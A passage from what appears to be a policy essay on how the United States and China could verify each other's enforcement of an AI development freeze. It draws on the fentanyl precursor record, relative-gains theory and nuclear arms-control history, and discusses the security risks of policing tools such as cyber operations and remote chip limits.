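Peer review is slow, however. Each country is reviewed about every six years, and a review usually takes more than a year, according to the FACT Coalition, an American group that campaigns for financial transparency. Assessors were due to visit the United States in March 2026, present their conclusions in October and publish a report in 2027. Peer review may also have less force against a great power. Money Laundering Bulletin's *The US might deserve poor marks in FATF's fifth MER* asks whether FATF would ever put the United States on its grey list, the public list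 of countries under increased monitoring, however bad the findings. For AI, the reviewers would have to come from the few countries that depend on neither Washington nor Beijing for their chips.

Planted test cases come closest to measuring how diligently a partner enforces the rules. Scher suggests sting operations to catch researchers willing to join a secret project, or chip owners willing to rent to one. Similar operations could test the enforcers. The two governments would agree that each may send a limited number of fake offenders into the other's system every year, without saying which ones they are. If a diligent partner stops 80 per cent of cases and a lax one 40 per cent, ten tests would give Washington strong evidence. Starting from even odds, it would put the chance that Beijing was diligent at about 0.97 if Beijing caught eight of the ten, and at about 0.12 if it caught five.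 The results would also help Washington interpret the 40 seizures. A partner that catches 80 per cent of the fakes presumably catches the same share of real offenders, so 40 seizures would mean about 50 attempts, of which 10 succeeded.

Test cases create a new excuse, because a government caught helping a real smuggler could claim it was only running a test. Each side would therefore have to leave a sealed description of every test with a neutral party beforehand. A more serious limit is that a fake company can test whether a customs office enforces the rules, but not whether Washington would confront the Emirati government.

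Joint teams would see more of how a partner handles real cases. The American nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher suggests something similar for AI companies. In joint policing, the inspectors would sit inside the other country's enforcement agencies, so both sides would have to give up some secrecy. The inspectors would need to choose which case files they review. If an agency neglected three cases in ten, a team that picked ten at random would have about a 3 per cent chance of picking none of the neglected ones. But the agency may never open a file on a case that would embarrass a client state.

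Of these methods, only intelligence has much chance of revealing what a patron says to its client in private. It revealed China's help for Pakistan's bomb, although Washington chose not to act on what it knew. Baker and colleagues point out that intelligence is also more adversarial than the alternatives and harder for third parties to verify. A government that relied on it might know its partner was shirking but be unable to prove it without exposing a spy.

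### Weakness or bad faith?

Even clear proof that a banned shipment got through does not show whether the government was too weak to stop it or let it through on purpose. The difference matters because a weak partner needs help, while a dishonest one would use that help to cheat more effectively. American and Chinese officials have argued over a similar question about fentanyl, a synthetic opioid.

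Counter-terrorism has the same difficulty. Governments often try to punish states that sponsor terrorists and to work with states that merely have terrorists on their territory. Bapat, De la Calle and colleagues (2016) point out in *Economic Sanctions, Transnational Terrorism, and the Incentive to Misrepresent* that outsiders often cannot tell the two apart. Punishing sponsors and helping hosts therefore gives sponsors a reason to pose as hosts. Likewise, if Washington excused weakness and punished only bad faith, any government it caught cheating would claim to be weak.

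The pattern of failures may help a state tell whether its partner is unable or unwilling to enforce the rules. If the partner catches about half of known violations, whoever is responsible, it is probably just not very good at enforcement. If it catches nine in ten violations by strangers but only one in ten by its own clients, it seems to be choosing whom to catch. Corruption can produce a similar pattern, though, because well-connected companies are the ones that can afford to bribe officials. A government's claim that it could not find a violation is also harder to believe if that government is effective when it cares about something. Beijing watches its domestic internet closely, so it would struggle to persuade Washington that it could not find a large illegal data centre in China. It could more plausibly say that it had missed a Chinese company's rented servers in Malaysia.

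A state can also test its partner by offering help after an enforcement failure. A government that was too weak to enforce has reason to accept training, equipment or a joint team in the office that failed, while a dishonest one has reason to refuse. An honest government might also refuse, in order to protect its secrets, so one refusal is weak evidence of cheating. But the two powers could agree in advance to excuse a failure only if the government responsible let outsiders help fix the problem. A dishonest government could still claim to be weak, but it would have to let its partner's officials into the office it had used to cheat.

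## What does the fentanyl record show about judging a rival's enforcement?

The fentanyl record shows that two governments can agree on most of the facts about enforcement and still disagree about whether one of them is trying to enforce the rules. Since 2019, China has adopted many of the drug controls that the United States wanted. American deaths from fentanyl and other synthetic opioids have roughly halved since their peak in 2022–23. Neither fact establishes how hard China has tried to enforce its controls, and researchers dispute whether those controls contributed to the fall in deaths.

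Chinese companies are the main sellers of precursors, the chemicals used to make fentanyl. Criminal groups make the drug mostly in Mexico, then smuggle it into the United States. Washington is therefore asking Beijing to police private companies for a rival's benefit. That should be easier than restraining a client state, because the companies are in China and subject to Chinese law.

### From class-wide control to export licences

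In 2016 and 2017, 97 per cent of the high-purity fentanyl that American authorities seized from incoming shipments came from China, according to *China Primer* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing. Chemists could evade a ban on any named drug by altering the molecule slightly. In December 2018, at a dinner that also produced a truce in the trade war, Xi promised Trump that China would control fentanyl drugs as a class. The control took effect in May 2019 and covered anything with the relevant chemical structure. Direct shipments from China to the United States almost stopped, but Mexican groups took over production and bought their precursor chemicals from China.

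On 5 August 2022 Beijing suspended cooperation with the United States against drugs because Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan that week. China's foreign ministry announced the suspension as one of eight countermeasures, which also broke off military contacts, cooperation on crime and the climate talks.

The suspension lasted 15 months. During 2023 Washington indicted and sanctioned Chinese companies and individuals it accused of supplying drug makers. In November Joe Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed to resume cooperation. Washington removed a forensic institute run by China's police ministry from a trade blacklist, because Beijing had called the listing an obstacle. A joint working group met in January 2024, and in September China put three more fentanyl precursors under control.

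After returning to office, Trump imposed a 10 per cent tariff on Chinese goods in February 2025, citing China's failure to stop the suppliers. He doubled it in March. After he and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, he cut it back to 10 per cent, and China began requiring licences to export 13 chemicals to the United States, Canada and Mexico. The White House had announced that China would "stop the shipment" of certain chemicals to North America, but a licence requirement doesn't guarantee that. Liu (2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, told Congress in *China’s Role in America’s Fentanyl Crisis* that exports of the 13 chemicals to other countries needed no such licence. A trafficker could therefore try to route them through one of those countries.

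In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the remaining 10 per cent tariff because the emergency law Trump had used did not authorise it. Beijing made no concession to get it removed, but still added three chemicals to the licensing list in May and two in September, bringing the total to 18, as ABC News' *China expands export control on drug precursors ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported.

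Relations between the United States and China over drugs are now fairly good. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reported that both sides saw "visible outcomes" from their cooperation, including dozens of arrests. The next item on Xinhua's list was the new AI dialogue. Yet in early December the White House extended its national emergency over drug trafficking for another year, according to EconoTimes' *White House Extends Global Illicit Drug Trafficking Emergency One Year* (2026).

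### Two verdicts on the same facts

China's fullest defence of its record is the State Council Information Office's white paper *Controlling Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025), published on the day Trump doubled the tariff. In its annual narcotics report, published the same month, the US State Department called Chinese enforcement "uneven and opaque".

| Fact | Washington's verdict | Beijing's verdict |
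|---|---|---|
| China controlled fentanyl drugs as a class in 2019 | Almost all direct shipments stopped, but Chinese companies now sell the ingredients | China was the first country to do this, although fentanyl had done it little harm |
| Drug makers still buy Chinese chemicals that are on no control list | China has often failed to act against the sellers | Foreign criminals exploit differences between countries' laws |
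| Tens of thousands of Americans die each year | Chinese suppliers bear much of the blame | The core problem is American demand |
| The United States imposed a fentanyl tariff in 2025 | China had failed to stop the suppliers | The tariff was blackmail and damaged cooperation |

Much of this quarrel is about what China was obliged to do. Selling a chemical that isn't on a control list may be legal, and many precursors have legitimate uses in medicines and plastics. Beijing can say that it enforced its rules, and Washington can reply that a government serious about the problem would have stopped obvious sales to illicit drug makers anyway. Two powers policing AI could have the same argument about whether a government should have stopped a training run just under the limit.

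Washington does not have a single verdict on China's enforcement either. The 2025 tariff order accused Beijing of making no substantial effort. In September 2026 Trump named China as one of 23 major drug-producing or transit countries, but he found that only Afghanistan, Bolivia, Burma and Colombia had failed in this way. The Spanish text in Guarisma's *Determinación Presidencial sobre países narcotraficantes* (2026) adds that a country's place on the list does not necessarily reflect its government's efforts.

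American officials have also had trouble telling weak enforcement from bad faith. The State Department has said it has no evidence that the Chinese government deliberately directs drug shipments to the United States. But according to ProPublica, which used Chinese corporate records and the findings of congressional investigators, a Chinese prison owned a chemical company for at least eight years while the company's network sold fentanyl products to Americans. In April 2024 a House committee went further and accused China of subsidising the trade, according to The Star's *China is subsidising global fentanyl supply, says report by US congressional panel* (2024). The prison's ownership shows that part of the state profited, but as with the sale of ring magnets to Pakistan, it is unclear whether Beijing knew.

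### Laws, arrests and seizures

New laws are the easiest measure to verify, and both governments cite them. They show that Beijing can write rules quickly when it wants to but, as Liu points out, not that anyone was refused a licence or lost a business. How quickly China follows UN listings may be slightly more informative. China controlled two fentanyl precursors in 2017, the year the UN listed them. It took more than two years to follow the UN's next listing, in 2022, and just over one year to follow the 2024 listing. The longest delay overlapped with the suspension, but three cases are too few to prove a connection.

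Arrests show effort more vividly, but the published ones are hard to interpret. Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026) reports that Chinese police arrested 21 people in August 2026 after a tip from the United States. The chemicals were for synthetic cannabinoids that dealers distributed in American prisons, not for fentanyl. The same month, a court in Wuhan sentenced a father and son to six years and five and a half years for illegally selling 123 batches of controlled substances. The American tip had come in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Chinese court sentences men in case solved through China-U.S. counternarcotics cooperation* (2026). Three years is a long wait for a sign of good faith, but complicated criminal cases are slow in every country.

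American prosecutions are mostly evidence of American effort. In September 2025, for example, a grand jury indicted 22 Chinese nationals and four Chinese companies, but the two countries have no extradition treaty, so anyone who stays in China is unlikely to face trial in the United States. A 2024 case is better evidence of what China did. When the Justice Department announced charges against the company Hubei Aoks, it said Chinese police had told it about arrests and the company's dissolution. The Justice Department had less reason than Beijing to make China look good, but its statement concerns only one company.

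Even a seizure figure of zero can be ambiguous. The white paper says that China has detected no smuggling of fentanyl drugs abroad since 2019, and that no company has applied to export the five precursors it then controlled. Either perfect enforcement or a failure to look would produce those zeros. American customs officers can check the claim about finished fentanyl at their own border, and they find almost none arriving directly from China. They cannot check precursors that go to Mexico. The white paper also counts more than 140,000 illegal advertisements blocked or removed by June 2024, but a seller can post a new one in minutes.

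Suppliers' behaviour is probably the best evidence of Chinese effort. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) has found that some Chinese companies are reluctant to sell controlled precursors abroad because of the new rules, and that many fentanyl cooks in Mexico may be struggling to get key ingredients. As an American agency, the DEA had little reason to exaggerate China's success, but its finding doesn't cover uncontrolled substitutes. Undercover buyers could ask a random sample of sellers for both controlled precursors and substitutes every year and record how many agreed to sell, much as planted test cases would measure the policing of AI chips.

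The United States would not score perfectly on such measures either. The DEA closed its offices in Shanghai and Guangzhou in 2024, just after cooperation resumed, and the American freeze on foreign aid in early 2025 temporarily halted programs against precursors and drug laboratories in Mexico. Chinese officials could cite both as signs of weak American effort.

### Did China bring the deaths down?

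The policy is meant to prevent deaths, so deaths are the most tempting measure. Synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, killed 77,695 people in the United States in the year to June 2023. The provisional figure for 2025 is 37,393.

A study in *Science* in January 2026, by Kasey Vangelov, Peter Reuter and others, attributed much of the decline in overdose deaths to a shortage of fentanyl that began around the middle of 2023. It found that seized fentanyl became weaker, police seized less of it, and complaints about supply rose on Reddit. Deaths fell in Canada too, despite its different drug policies. According to Maryland Today's *Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Led to Drop in Opioid Overdose Deaths*, the researchers thought Chinese restrictions on precursors were the most likely cause of the shortage. Prescott (2026), in *Foreign Policy Outcomes Can Be Hard to Measure. This One Isn’t*, credits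 American diplomacy for those restrictions. He took part in that diplomacy as a Biden official, so he is not a neutral judge.

Deaths began to fall in mid-2023, while official cooperation was still suspended, which is a problem for the view that such cooperation is a sign of enforcement. Prescott argues that months of quiet talks were already having an effect before the November summit. If so, Beijing was acting against suppliers while publicly refusing to work with Washington. Otherwise, the early fall in deaths had little to do with China.

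Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026), in *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, tested the shortage theory region by region and found it weak. The DEA's national purity figure doubled from 12.8 to 25.8 per cent between July 2022 and September 2023. If purity drove deaths, they should have risen, but the monthly death rate fell by 45 per cent in the Midwest, 20 per cent in the Northeast and 15 per cent in the South. It rose only in the West, by 9 per cent. Over the next year, purity dropped by more than half and death rates fell by 44 to 49 per cent in all four regions, as the theory predicts. But many things rose and fell together after the pandemic. Deaths correlated more strongly with consumer price inflation (0.63) than the *Science* study had found they did with purity (0.37).

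Dasgupta and colleagues had to compare deaths in each region with a single national purity figure, over periods of only 15 and 12 months, so they could have missed a real effect. The DEA had concentrated on large wholesale samples in 2023 and 2024, which made its purity figures less reliable for both sides of the argument. The work by Dasgupta and colleagues weakens the case that China was the main cause, but does not rule out that it helped.

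Other explanations for the decline in overdose deaths don't require any action by China. American doctors wrote 46.8 opioid prescriptions per 100 people in 2019 and 37.5 in 2023, so fewer patients were exposed to a drug that might lead them to fentanyl. *Why have overdose deaths decreased?* notes that a model published in 2022 had predicted that deaths would peak in 2023. *Proportion of Fentanyl Reports in Illicit Drug Seizures and Opioid Mortality* links the falling share of fentanyl in seized drugs to about 9 per cent of the decline, though that share does not measure purity. Treatment and naloxone, which reverses overdoses, probably saved lives too.

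Liu concludes that Chinese controls may have contributed to the fall in deaths alongside other causes, which seems about right. Washington can therefore learn little about Beijing's effort from the number of deaths. If a large fall had a 90 per cent chance of happening with a diligent Beijing and a 70 per cent chance with a lax one, seeing it would raise Washington's estimate of the probability that Beijing was diligent only from 50 to 56 per cent.

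### What moved Beijing?

The case that American pressure worked rests on timing, since indictments and sanctions preceded the agreement of November 2023 and the tariff preceded the export licences of November 2025. But each agreement also gave Beijing something it wanted, the removal of its forensic institute from the blacklist in 2023 and a lower tariff in 2025. Before the Busan bargain, the tariff had led to little clearly new action on fentanyl. China placed controls on two more precursors in July 2025, but UN rules already required that, and according to the March white paper the work was under way by then.

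The Supreme Court removed the tariff, which provided a rough test of whether fear of it was the main reason Beijing kept working. If it was, progress should have stalled, but the licensing list grew twice. The test is rough because Trump could still raise tariffs in other ways and Beijing still wanted a wider trade deal. The September summit, for example, produced a reciprocal tariff reduction of $30 billion.

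The state of the wider relationship fits the dates best. Beijing promised class-wide control at one summit, resumed cooperation at another, and announced its three batches of export licences close to three others. It stopped cooperating because of a dispute over Taiwan. This suggests that Beijing treats drug control partly as a favour to grant when relations improve. But governments also exchange threats and rewards at summits, so the dates cannot fully separate the three explanations. The dates are also better evidence about announcements than about enforcement, because a ministry can time a new list for a summit more easily than it can time its inspectors' work.

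### What carries over to AI

A suspension like the one in 2022 would be more dangerous in AI, because in 15 months a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could complete about 38 training runs at the level that Scher and colleagues would ban. Each government could keep searching alone, but without the other's intelligence and help. An agreement could require enforcement to continue during other disputes, and technical staff to stay in place when diplomats stop meeting. But neither government could be sure that the other would honour such a clause in a crisis over Taiwan.

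Beijing could suspend drug cooperation with little harm to itself because most of the people dying were Americans. Suspending AI cooperation would be riskier for Beijing if it also feared the forbidden projects. Online fraud, which robs people in both countries, offers a more encouraging precedent. Xinhua reported in August 2026 that American and Chinese police had joined the United Arab Emirates in an operation that broke up nine fraud centres and caught 276 suspects. That is joint policing in a third country, though the host took part and the suspects apparently had no powerful protector. A shared danger does not guarantee continued cooperation, since the climate talks stopped on the same day as the drug cooperation.

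AI chips should also be easier to police than chemicals. A few companies design and make nearly all the advanced chips, while China has a vast chemical industry that sells many precursors for lawful purposes. Chip purchases also involve larger sums. The US Treasury says one Mexican bank handled $2.1 million in payments over four years to Chinese companies that had shipped precursors for illicit use. At 2025 prices, that would have bought about 67 H100s, far too few to train a leading model. The comparison is less reassuring for published models, which criminals can download for free.

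Drug control can do a lot of good even if it often fails, because every shipment that police stop may save lives. A freeze on dangerous AI has much less room for error, because a single finished model might cause the harm the freeze was meant to prevent.

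## Why would the country that is behind help freeze the race?

A freeze would hold the United States and China roughly where they are, so China, which is behind, would be agreeing to stay behind. Under joint policing, it would also have to help hold other countries in place. Beijing might still accept if it expected to fall further behind in an open race, or if Washington gave it something in return. Washington also has doubts, because a freeze would end its chance to pull further ahead.

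### The gap at the end of 2026

China is months behind in AI models but years behind in the hardware that trains and runs them. In July, Chris McGuire estimated in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) that Chinese developers were six to eight months behind. In November, the writer Dan Wang estimated in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the American lead was six to nine months.

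Tests of the models are less clear about how far behind China is. In April, Fortune (2026) quoted a Stanford study which found that China appeared to have nearly erased the American lead. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index of general ability in October. It scored 55 and ranked fourth, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. But *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in early December it was still 11 or 12 points behind the best closed models.

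American and British government testers found a much wider gap in hacking. In July they gave the earlier Kimi K3 an overall score of 32.2 per cent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). A lead in hacking threatens a rival more than a lead in office work, so this result probably matters more to Beijing than the general index does.

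Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times as much computing capacity as China. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, puts the ratio at about nine. Epoch AI compared the largest sites in November. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite pictures of the cooling equipment at Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, to work out how much power the buildings could use, and then how many chips would fill them. They estimate that Horinger has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, and plausibly anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much. Of the other Chinese sites they reviewed closely, only two are likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects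 that the site will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

China's great advantage is electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how its new power supply could help narrow the gap. But China is short of chips to use that power. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but it also expects Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte to grow from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times over the same period.

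Chinese developers have closed part of the gap with American models by using American technology. According to the White House, Moonshot distilled American models and trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. In November, Washington and the American developers moved to block smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation all at once (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). If those measures work, the gap may grow.

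In May, Bessent said he did not think the United States and China would be discussing AI if China were leading, according to a Reuters report in TechCentral. He planned to put "US best practices, US values" into the rules and then spread them to the rest of the world. In July, Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist, complained of similar American aims. Asia Times (2026) reported his view that Washington wanted rules that would lock other nations into permanent disadvantage, and that it would not compromise on what China really cared about, access to technology and looser export controls. Chen is not an official, but Bessent's remarks lend his complaint some support.

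### Weighing a gain against a rival's gain

Theorists of international relations call this a problem of relative gains. In 1988 the American political scientist Joseph Grieco expressed it in a formula:

$$U = V - k(W - V).$$

*V* is what a state gains from an agreement, and *W* is what its rival gains. The weight *k* is how much the state minds the difference, and *U* is what the agreement is worth to the state after accounting for that difference. A state with a *k* of zero cares only about its own gain.

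Suppose a freeze is worth 3 to China and 5 to the United States, compared with letting the race go on. If China's *k* is 1, then *U* = 3 − 2 = 1 and it accepts. If its *k* is 2, then *U* = 3 − 4 = −1 and it refuses, although the freeze would make it better off.

| Offer | V (China) | W (United States) | U if k = 1 | U if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze alone | 3 | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| Freeze that also makes each side safer by 2 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
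| Freeze in which Washington hands over 0.5 of its gain | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

An equal safety benefit leaves the difference between the two states at 2, but it gives the more jealous state enough to accept that difference. A transfer from Washington reduces the difference by twice the amount transferred, because one side loses what the other gains. For the more jealous state, half a point from Washington is therefore worth more than a safety benefit of two points to each side.

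These gains depend on how the race would otherwise go, which neither government knows. Suppose China is eight months behind today. If Beijing expects to narrow the gap to four months within a few years, a freeze would leave it four months further behind than it expects to be. If Washington expects to widen the gap to 16 months, a freeze would leave its lead eight months shorter than it expects. Both would then refuse, although their forecasts cannot both be right. If each instead expected to lose ground, both would have good reason to accept a freeze.

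Parrack's figures suggest that China will fall further behind unless it keeps copying American results, so a freeze now would suit it better than a freeze later. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which may let it do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. A Global Times commentary quoted by Asia Times is more optimistic about China's prospects, arguing that Washington has given up hope of knocking China out of the race and is only trying to make its advantage last. Anyone in Beijing who believes that has little reason to support a freeze.

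### Can the leader use its lead?

Grieco's formula does not explain where *k* comes from. Robert Powell offered an explanation in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), using a game in which states care only about their own gains. The states first decide whether to cooperate, and then either may attack the other. If war would do an attacker little harm, the state that gained more from cooperating could use its extra strength to attack, so the other refuses to cooperate. If war would do an attacker too much harm to be worth starting, the other can accept the same unequal deal. The states want the same things in both cases, so their different choices come from how useful force is.

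*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a blog post that recommends Powell's work, adds that some goods are relative by nature. Its example is disputed land on the border between China and India, where one country's share is whatever the other does not hold. A lead in AI is similar, because China cannot gain a month on the United States without the United States losing a month of its lead. The safety that a freeze might bring is different, because both countries can have more of it.

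Nuclear weapons would make war between the two powers extremely destructive, which should keep *k* low. But advanced AI might make a lead usable by letting one side disable the other's networks or find its missile submarines. Trump seems to believe something like this, and said in July that "whoever wins that race is probably going to win." The belief that AI could decide a war makes a freeze more valuable, but it also makes an unequal freeze harder to accept. Fear of losing control of AI doesn't have this drawback, because a system that nobody can control is not much use as a weapon.

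In his reply, *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Duncan Snidal agrees that relative gains get in the way of cooperation when only two states matter to each other. They matter less when there are more than two competitors, because a state that falls slightly behind one rival may be moving ahead of all the others. They also matter much less if the situation is not a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does.

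Grieco's formula can show the effect. In this example, China has a *k* of 2 and compares its gain of 3 with a weighted average of other countries' gains. The United States gains 5 and the rest gain nothing. If China puts 80 per cent of the weight on the United States, the average is 4 and *U* = 3 − 2(4 − 3) = 1, so China accepts. It refuses only when the American share of the weight rises above 90 per cent. Joint policing should strengthen the effect, because it would keep both powers ahead of any third party trying to catch up.

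According to a research proposal in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, Snidal's conclusions fail for public goods when many states are involved. Safety from dangerous AI is a public good, since other countries would enjoy it without helping with the policing, but most of those countries are not close competitors of either power. A bigger difficulty is that Beijing probably fears American projects most. When it compares its position with that of other countries, it may well give the United States more than 90 per cent of the weight, in which case staying ahead of France or the Emirates would do little to make up for remaining behind the United States.

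### Followers who refused and followers who signed

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, and no great power could veto the punishment of violators. Washington would stop making bombs and give up those it had only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, and most questions of control would be settled afterwards. In December the UN's atomic energy commission backed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Moscow, and the Soviets tested their own bomb in August 1949.

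Even if Washington had kept every promise, American scientists would have known how to build a bomb, while Soviet scientists would have had to stop before they learned how. That fits the theory of relative gains well, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because Stalin might have rejected an equal deal too. He had already ordered a crash program and did not want foreign inspectors in a closed country.

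China raised the same objection to the test ban of 1963, which Harriman negotiated in Moscow while he was sounding out Khrushchev about China. The treaty banned all nuclear tests except those underground. On 31 July the Chinese government called it a fraud that would consolidate the nuclear monopoly of its drafters, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. They could keep their weapons and continue testing underground, while a country that had never tested would find it harder to start. China called instead for the complete destruction of nuclear weapons.

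But the Soviet Union signed that same treaty with far fewer warheads than the United States had, and it later helped to enforce the NPT. China joined the NPT in 1992. In 1996 it signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, though it has never ratified it. By then China had carried out 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000. Neither the Soviet Union nor China had caught up when it signed, but both had enough weapons to retaliate, which made the American lead hard to use against them, as Powell's argument would predict.

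Snidal's argument also fits some of this record. The Soviet Union faced one nuclear rival in 1946, and by 1963 it had several potential rivals to hold back. But China also faced several nuclear powers in 1963 and refused to join the test ban, so the number of competitors cannot be the whole explanation.

China's position in AI today is more like the Soviet Union's position in nuclear weapons in 1963 than like China's own was then, because China already has models not far behind the best. The comparison is doubtful, though, because there may be no amount of AI that is enough to deter a stronger rival. A few dozen warheads can deter a country that has thousands, but nobody knows whether a weaker AI can deter a stronger one. The number of AIs may also matter, as well as their quality. Parrack argues that with nine times China's computing power, the United States could field several AI defenders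 against every Chinese attacker.

### Why Washington might refuse

A freeze would also stop the leader from extending its lead. Anthropic has argued that democracies should aim for a commanding lead by 2028, by tightening chip controls and disrupting the distillation of American models. It says such a lead would help efforts to discuss safety with Chinese experts, but warns that the chance to secure it may not last. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would profit from the policy it recommends. Still, many people in Washington hold a similar view, which implies that a freeze should wait until the lead has grown. China would then have even more reason to call the terms unfair.

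Parrack thinks the United States has room to slow down. If 3.5 times the computing power makes research only 1.9 times as fast, an American laboratory could match its Chinese counterpart's pace with about 29 per cent of its own computing power and spend the rest on safety and security. Parrack also thinks the present lead is partly an illusion, because China could steal the weights or the methods behind it. If so, Washington would give up less by slowing down than it thinks.

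But Parrack is defending a slowdown that Washington would control, in which American companies would continue to deploy AI and keep all their chips. A binding freeze would stop the United States from using those chips to speed up research. The case for slowing down also depends on the American advantage in computing power, which is what Beijing would most like to reduce.

### What could Washington offer?

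Giving China access to American AI for medicine, science and business would be the cheapest form of compensation, but Beijing would probably not value it highly because Washington could cut off access in any dispute. American developers may also not want to provide it. Semafor reported that Anthropic refused to give a Chinese think tank access to its Mythos model.

Chips would be worth much more. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million Nvidia H200s, delivered in 2026, would give China more computing power than it could produce until 2028 or 2029. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so three million would equal some 37 data centres the size of Horinger. The scale would make this a serious offer but also a frightening one, because a chip that runs a permitted model can also help to train a forbidden one, and China would keep the hardware if the freeze collapsed.

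Washington could limit the risk by delivering the chips to monitored sites in instalments. Three million chips over five years is 50,000 a month, and Washington could stop deliveries at the first serious violation. Beijing would also take a risk, because it would give up its chance to catch up in return for deliveries that a later US president might cancel. It would therefore want a large first instalment, while Washington would want a small one.

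Scher and colleagues' limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP would apply to both countries but favor the United States, because American developers would keep the better models they had trained before it took effect, just as American scientists would have kept their knowledge under the Baruch Plan. A fairer agreement would set the ceiling at the level of the best existing American model and let China reach it before stopping. That would take perhaps six to nine months at China's recent pace, or longer without American chips. The United States would lose its lead in models but keep its lead in computing power. People who fear losing control of AI would dislike the extra training, although it would produce nothing more capable than what the United States already had.

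An equal limit on total computing power is less realistic, since the United States would have to shut down at least six-sevenths of its capacity. The two powers could agree on an unequal ratio instead. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five that the United States and Britain each kept. In return, both promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases in much of the western Pacific, which made their larger fleets harder to use against Japan. The bargain lasted until 1934, when Japan gave notice that it would leave.

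The nearest equivalent in AI would be an American promise not to use its lead in certain ways, such as against the networks that control China's nuclear forces. Japan could see whether the Americans were fortifying Guam, but China would find it much harder to tell what American software was for.

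## Would the means of policing threaten the partner as well?

Most of the tools that could stop a forbidden AI project in a third country would also work against the partner. A government that can find a hidden data centre in Malaysia, break into its network and destroy it could do much the same in Tennessee or Inner Mongolia. Cutting off chips is the least alarming of these tools, since the partner would notice quickly and would keep the chips it already had. Cyber operations are probably the most alarming, because they depend on secrecy.

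Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would let members use such tools on each other as well as on outsiders, so each power would be helping to build tools that its partner might one day use on it. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, members may act against a state or group if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence, using cyber or military attacks as a last resort. That wording would cover the partner. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, during which the treaty's council could act to ensure that it could not pursue superintelligence afterwards.

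### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the British navy as an example. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also raid other countries' coasts, stop their trade and cut off their colonies. Germany had reason to fear it whatever the British intended.

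According to Jervis, the severity of the dilemma depends on whether offence or defence has the advantage, and on whether states can tell offensive weapons and policies from defensive ones. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. If offence has the advantage and looks the same as defence, peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors and have good reason to strike first. If defence has the advantage and looks different from offence, a state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours, and an aggressor's purchases reveal its intentions. The other two combinations fall in between.

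Policing does badly on the second test. Jervis counts a weapon as purely defensive if, like a fort, it can keep others out of a state's territory but can't enter theirs. Most policing tools have to reach into other countries. He adds that even a peaceful state will want offensive weapons if it has promised to attack on behalf of a third party, so states with extensive commitments often have to behave like aggressors. A promise to shut down forbidden AI projects anywhere in the world would be a very extensive commitment.

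The first test is more favourable because of nuclear weapons. Neither power can protect its cities from the other's missiles, but each can retaliate, which Jervis treats as equivalent to an advantage for the defence. This equivalence holds only while the retaliatory forces are safe. A policing tool that could also reach the networks controlling China's missiles would worry Beijing far more than one that could only damage data centres.

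Even when offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart, a state's choice between them does not always reveal its motives. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, points out that when defence has the advantage, every kind of state has reason to choose defensive weapons, so choosing them proves little. A power that policed third parties only by harmless means would threaten its partner less, but the partner would not learn much about its intentions.

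### Five tools

| Tool | What it could do to the partner | Warning the partner would get |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence on data centres | Show where to steal or attack | Little |
| Control over chip supply | Slow its growth | Plenty |
| Remote limits built into chips | Slow or stop many chips at once | Perhaps none |
| Cyber operations | Damage laboratories, power grids or weapons | Perhaps none |
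| Strikes | Destroy data centres or military bases | Some, but not about the target |

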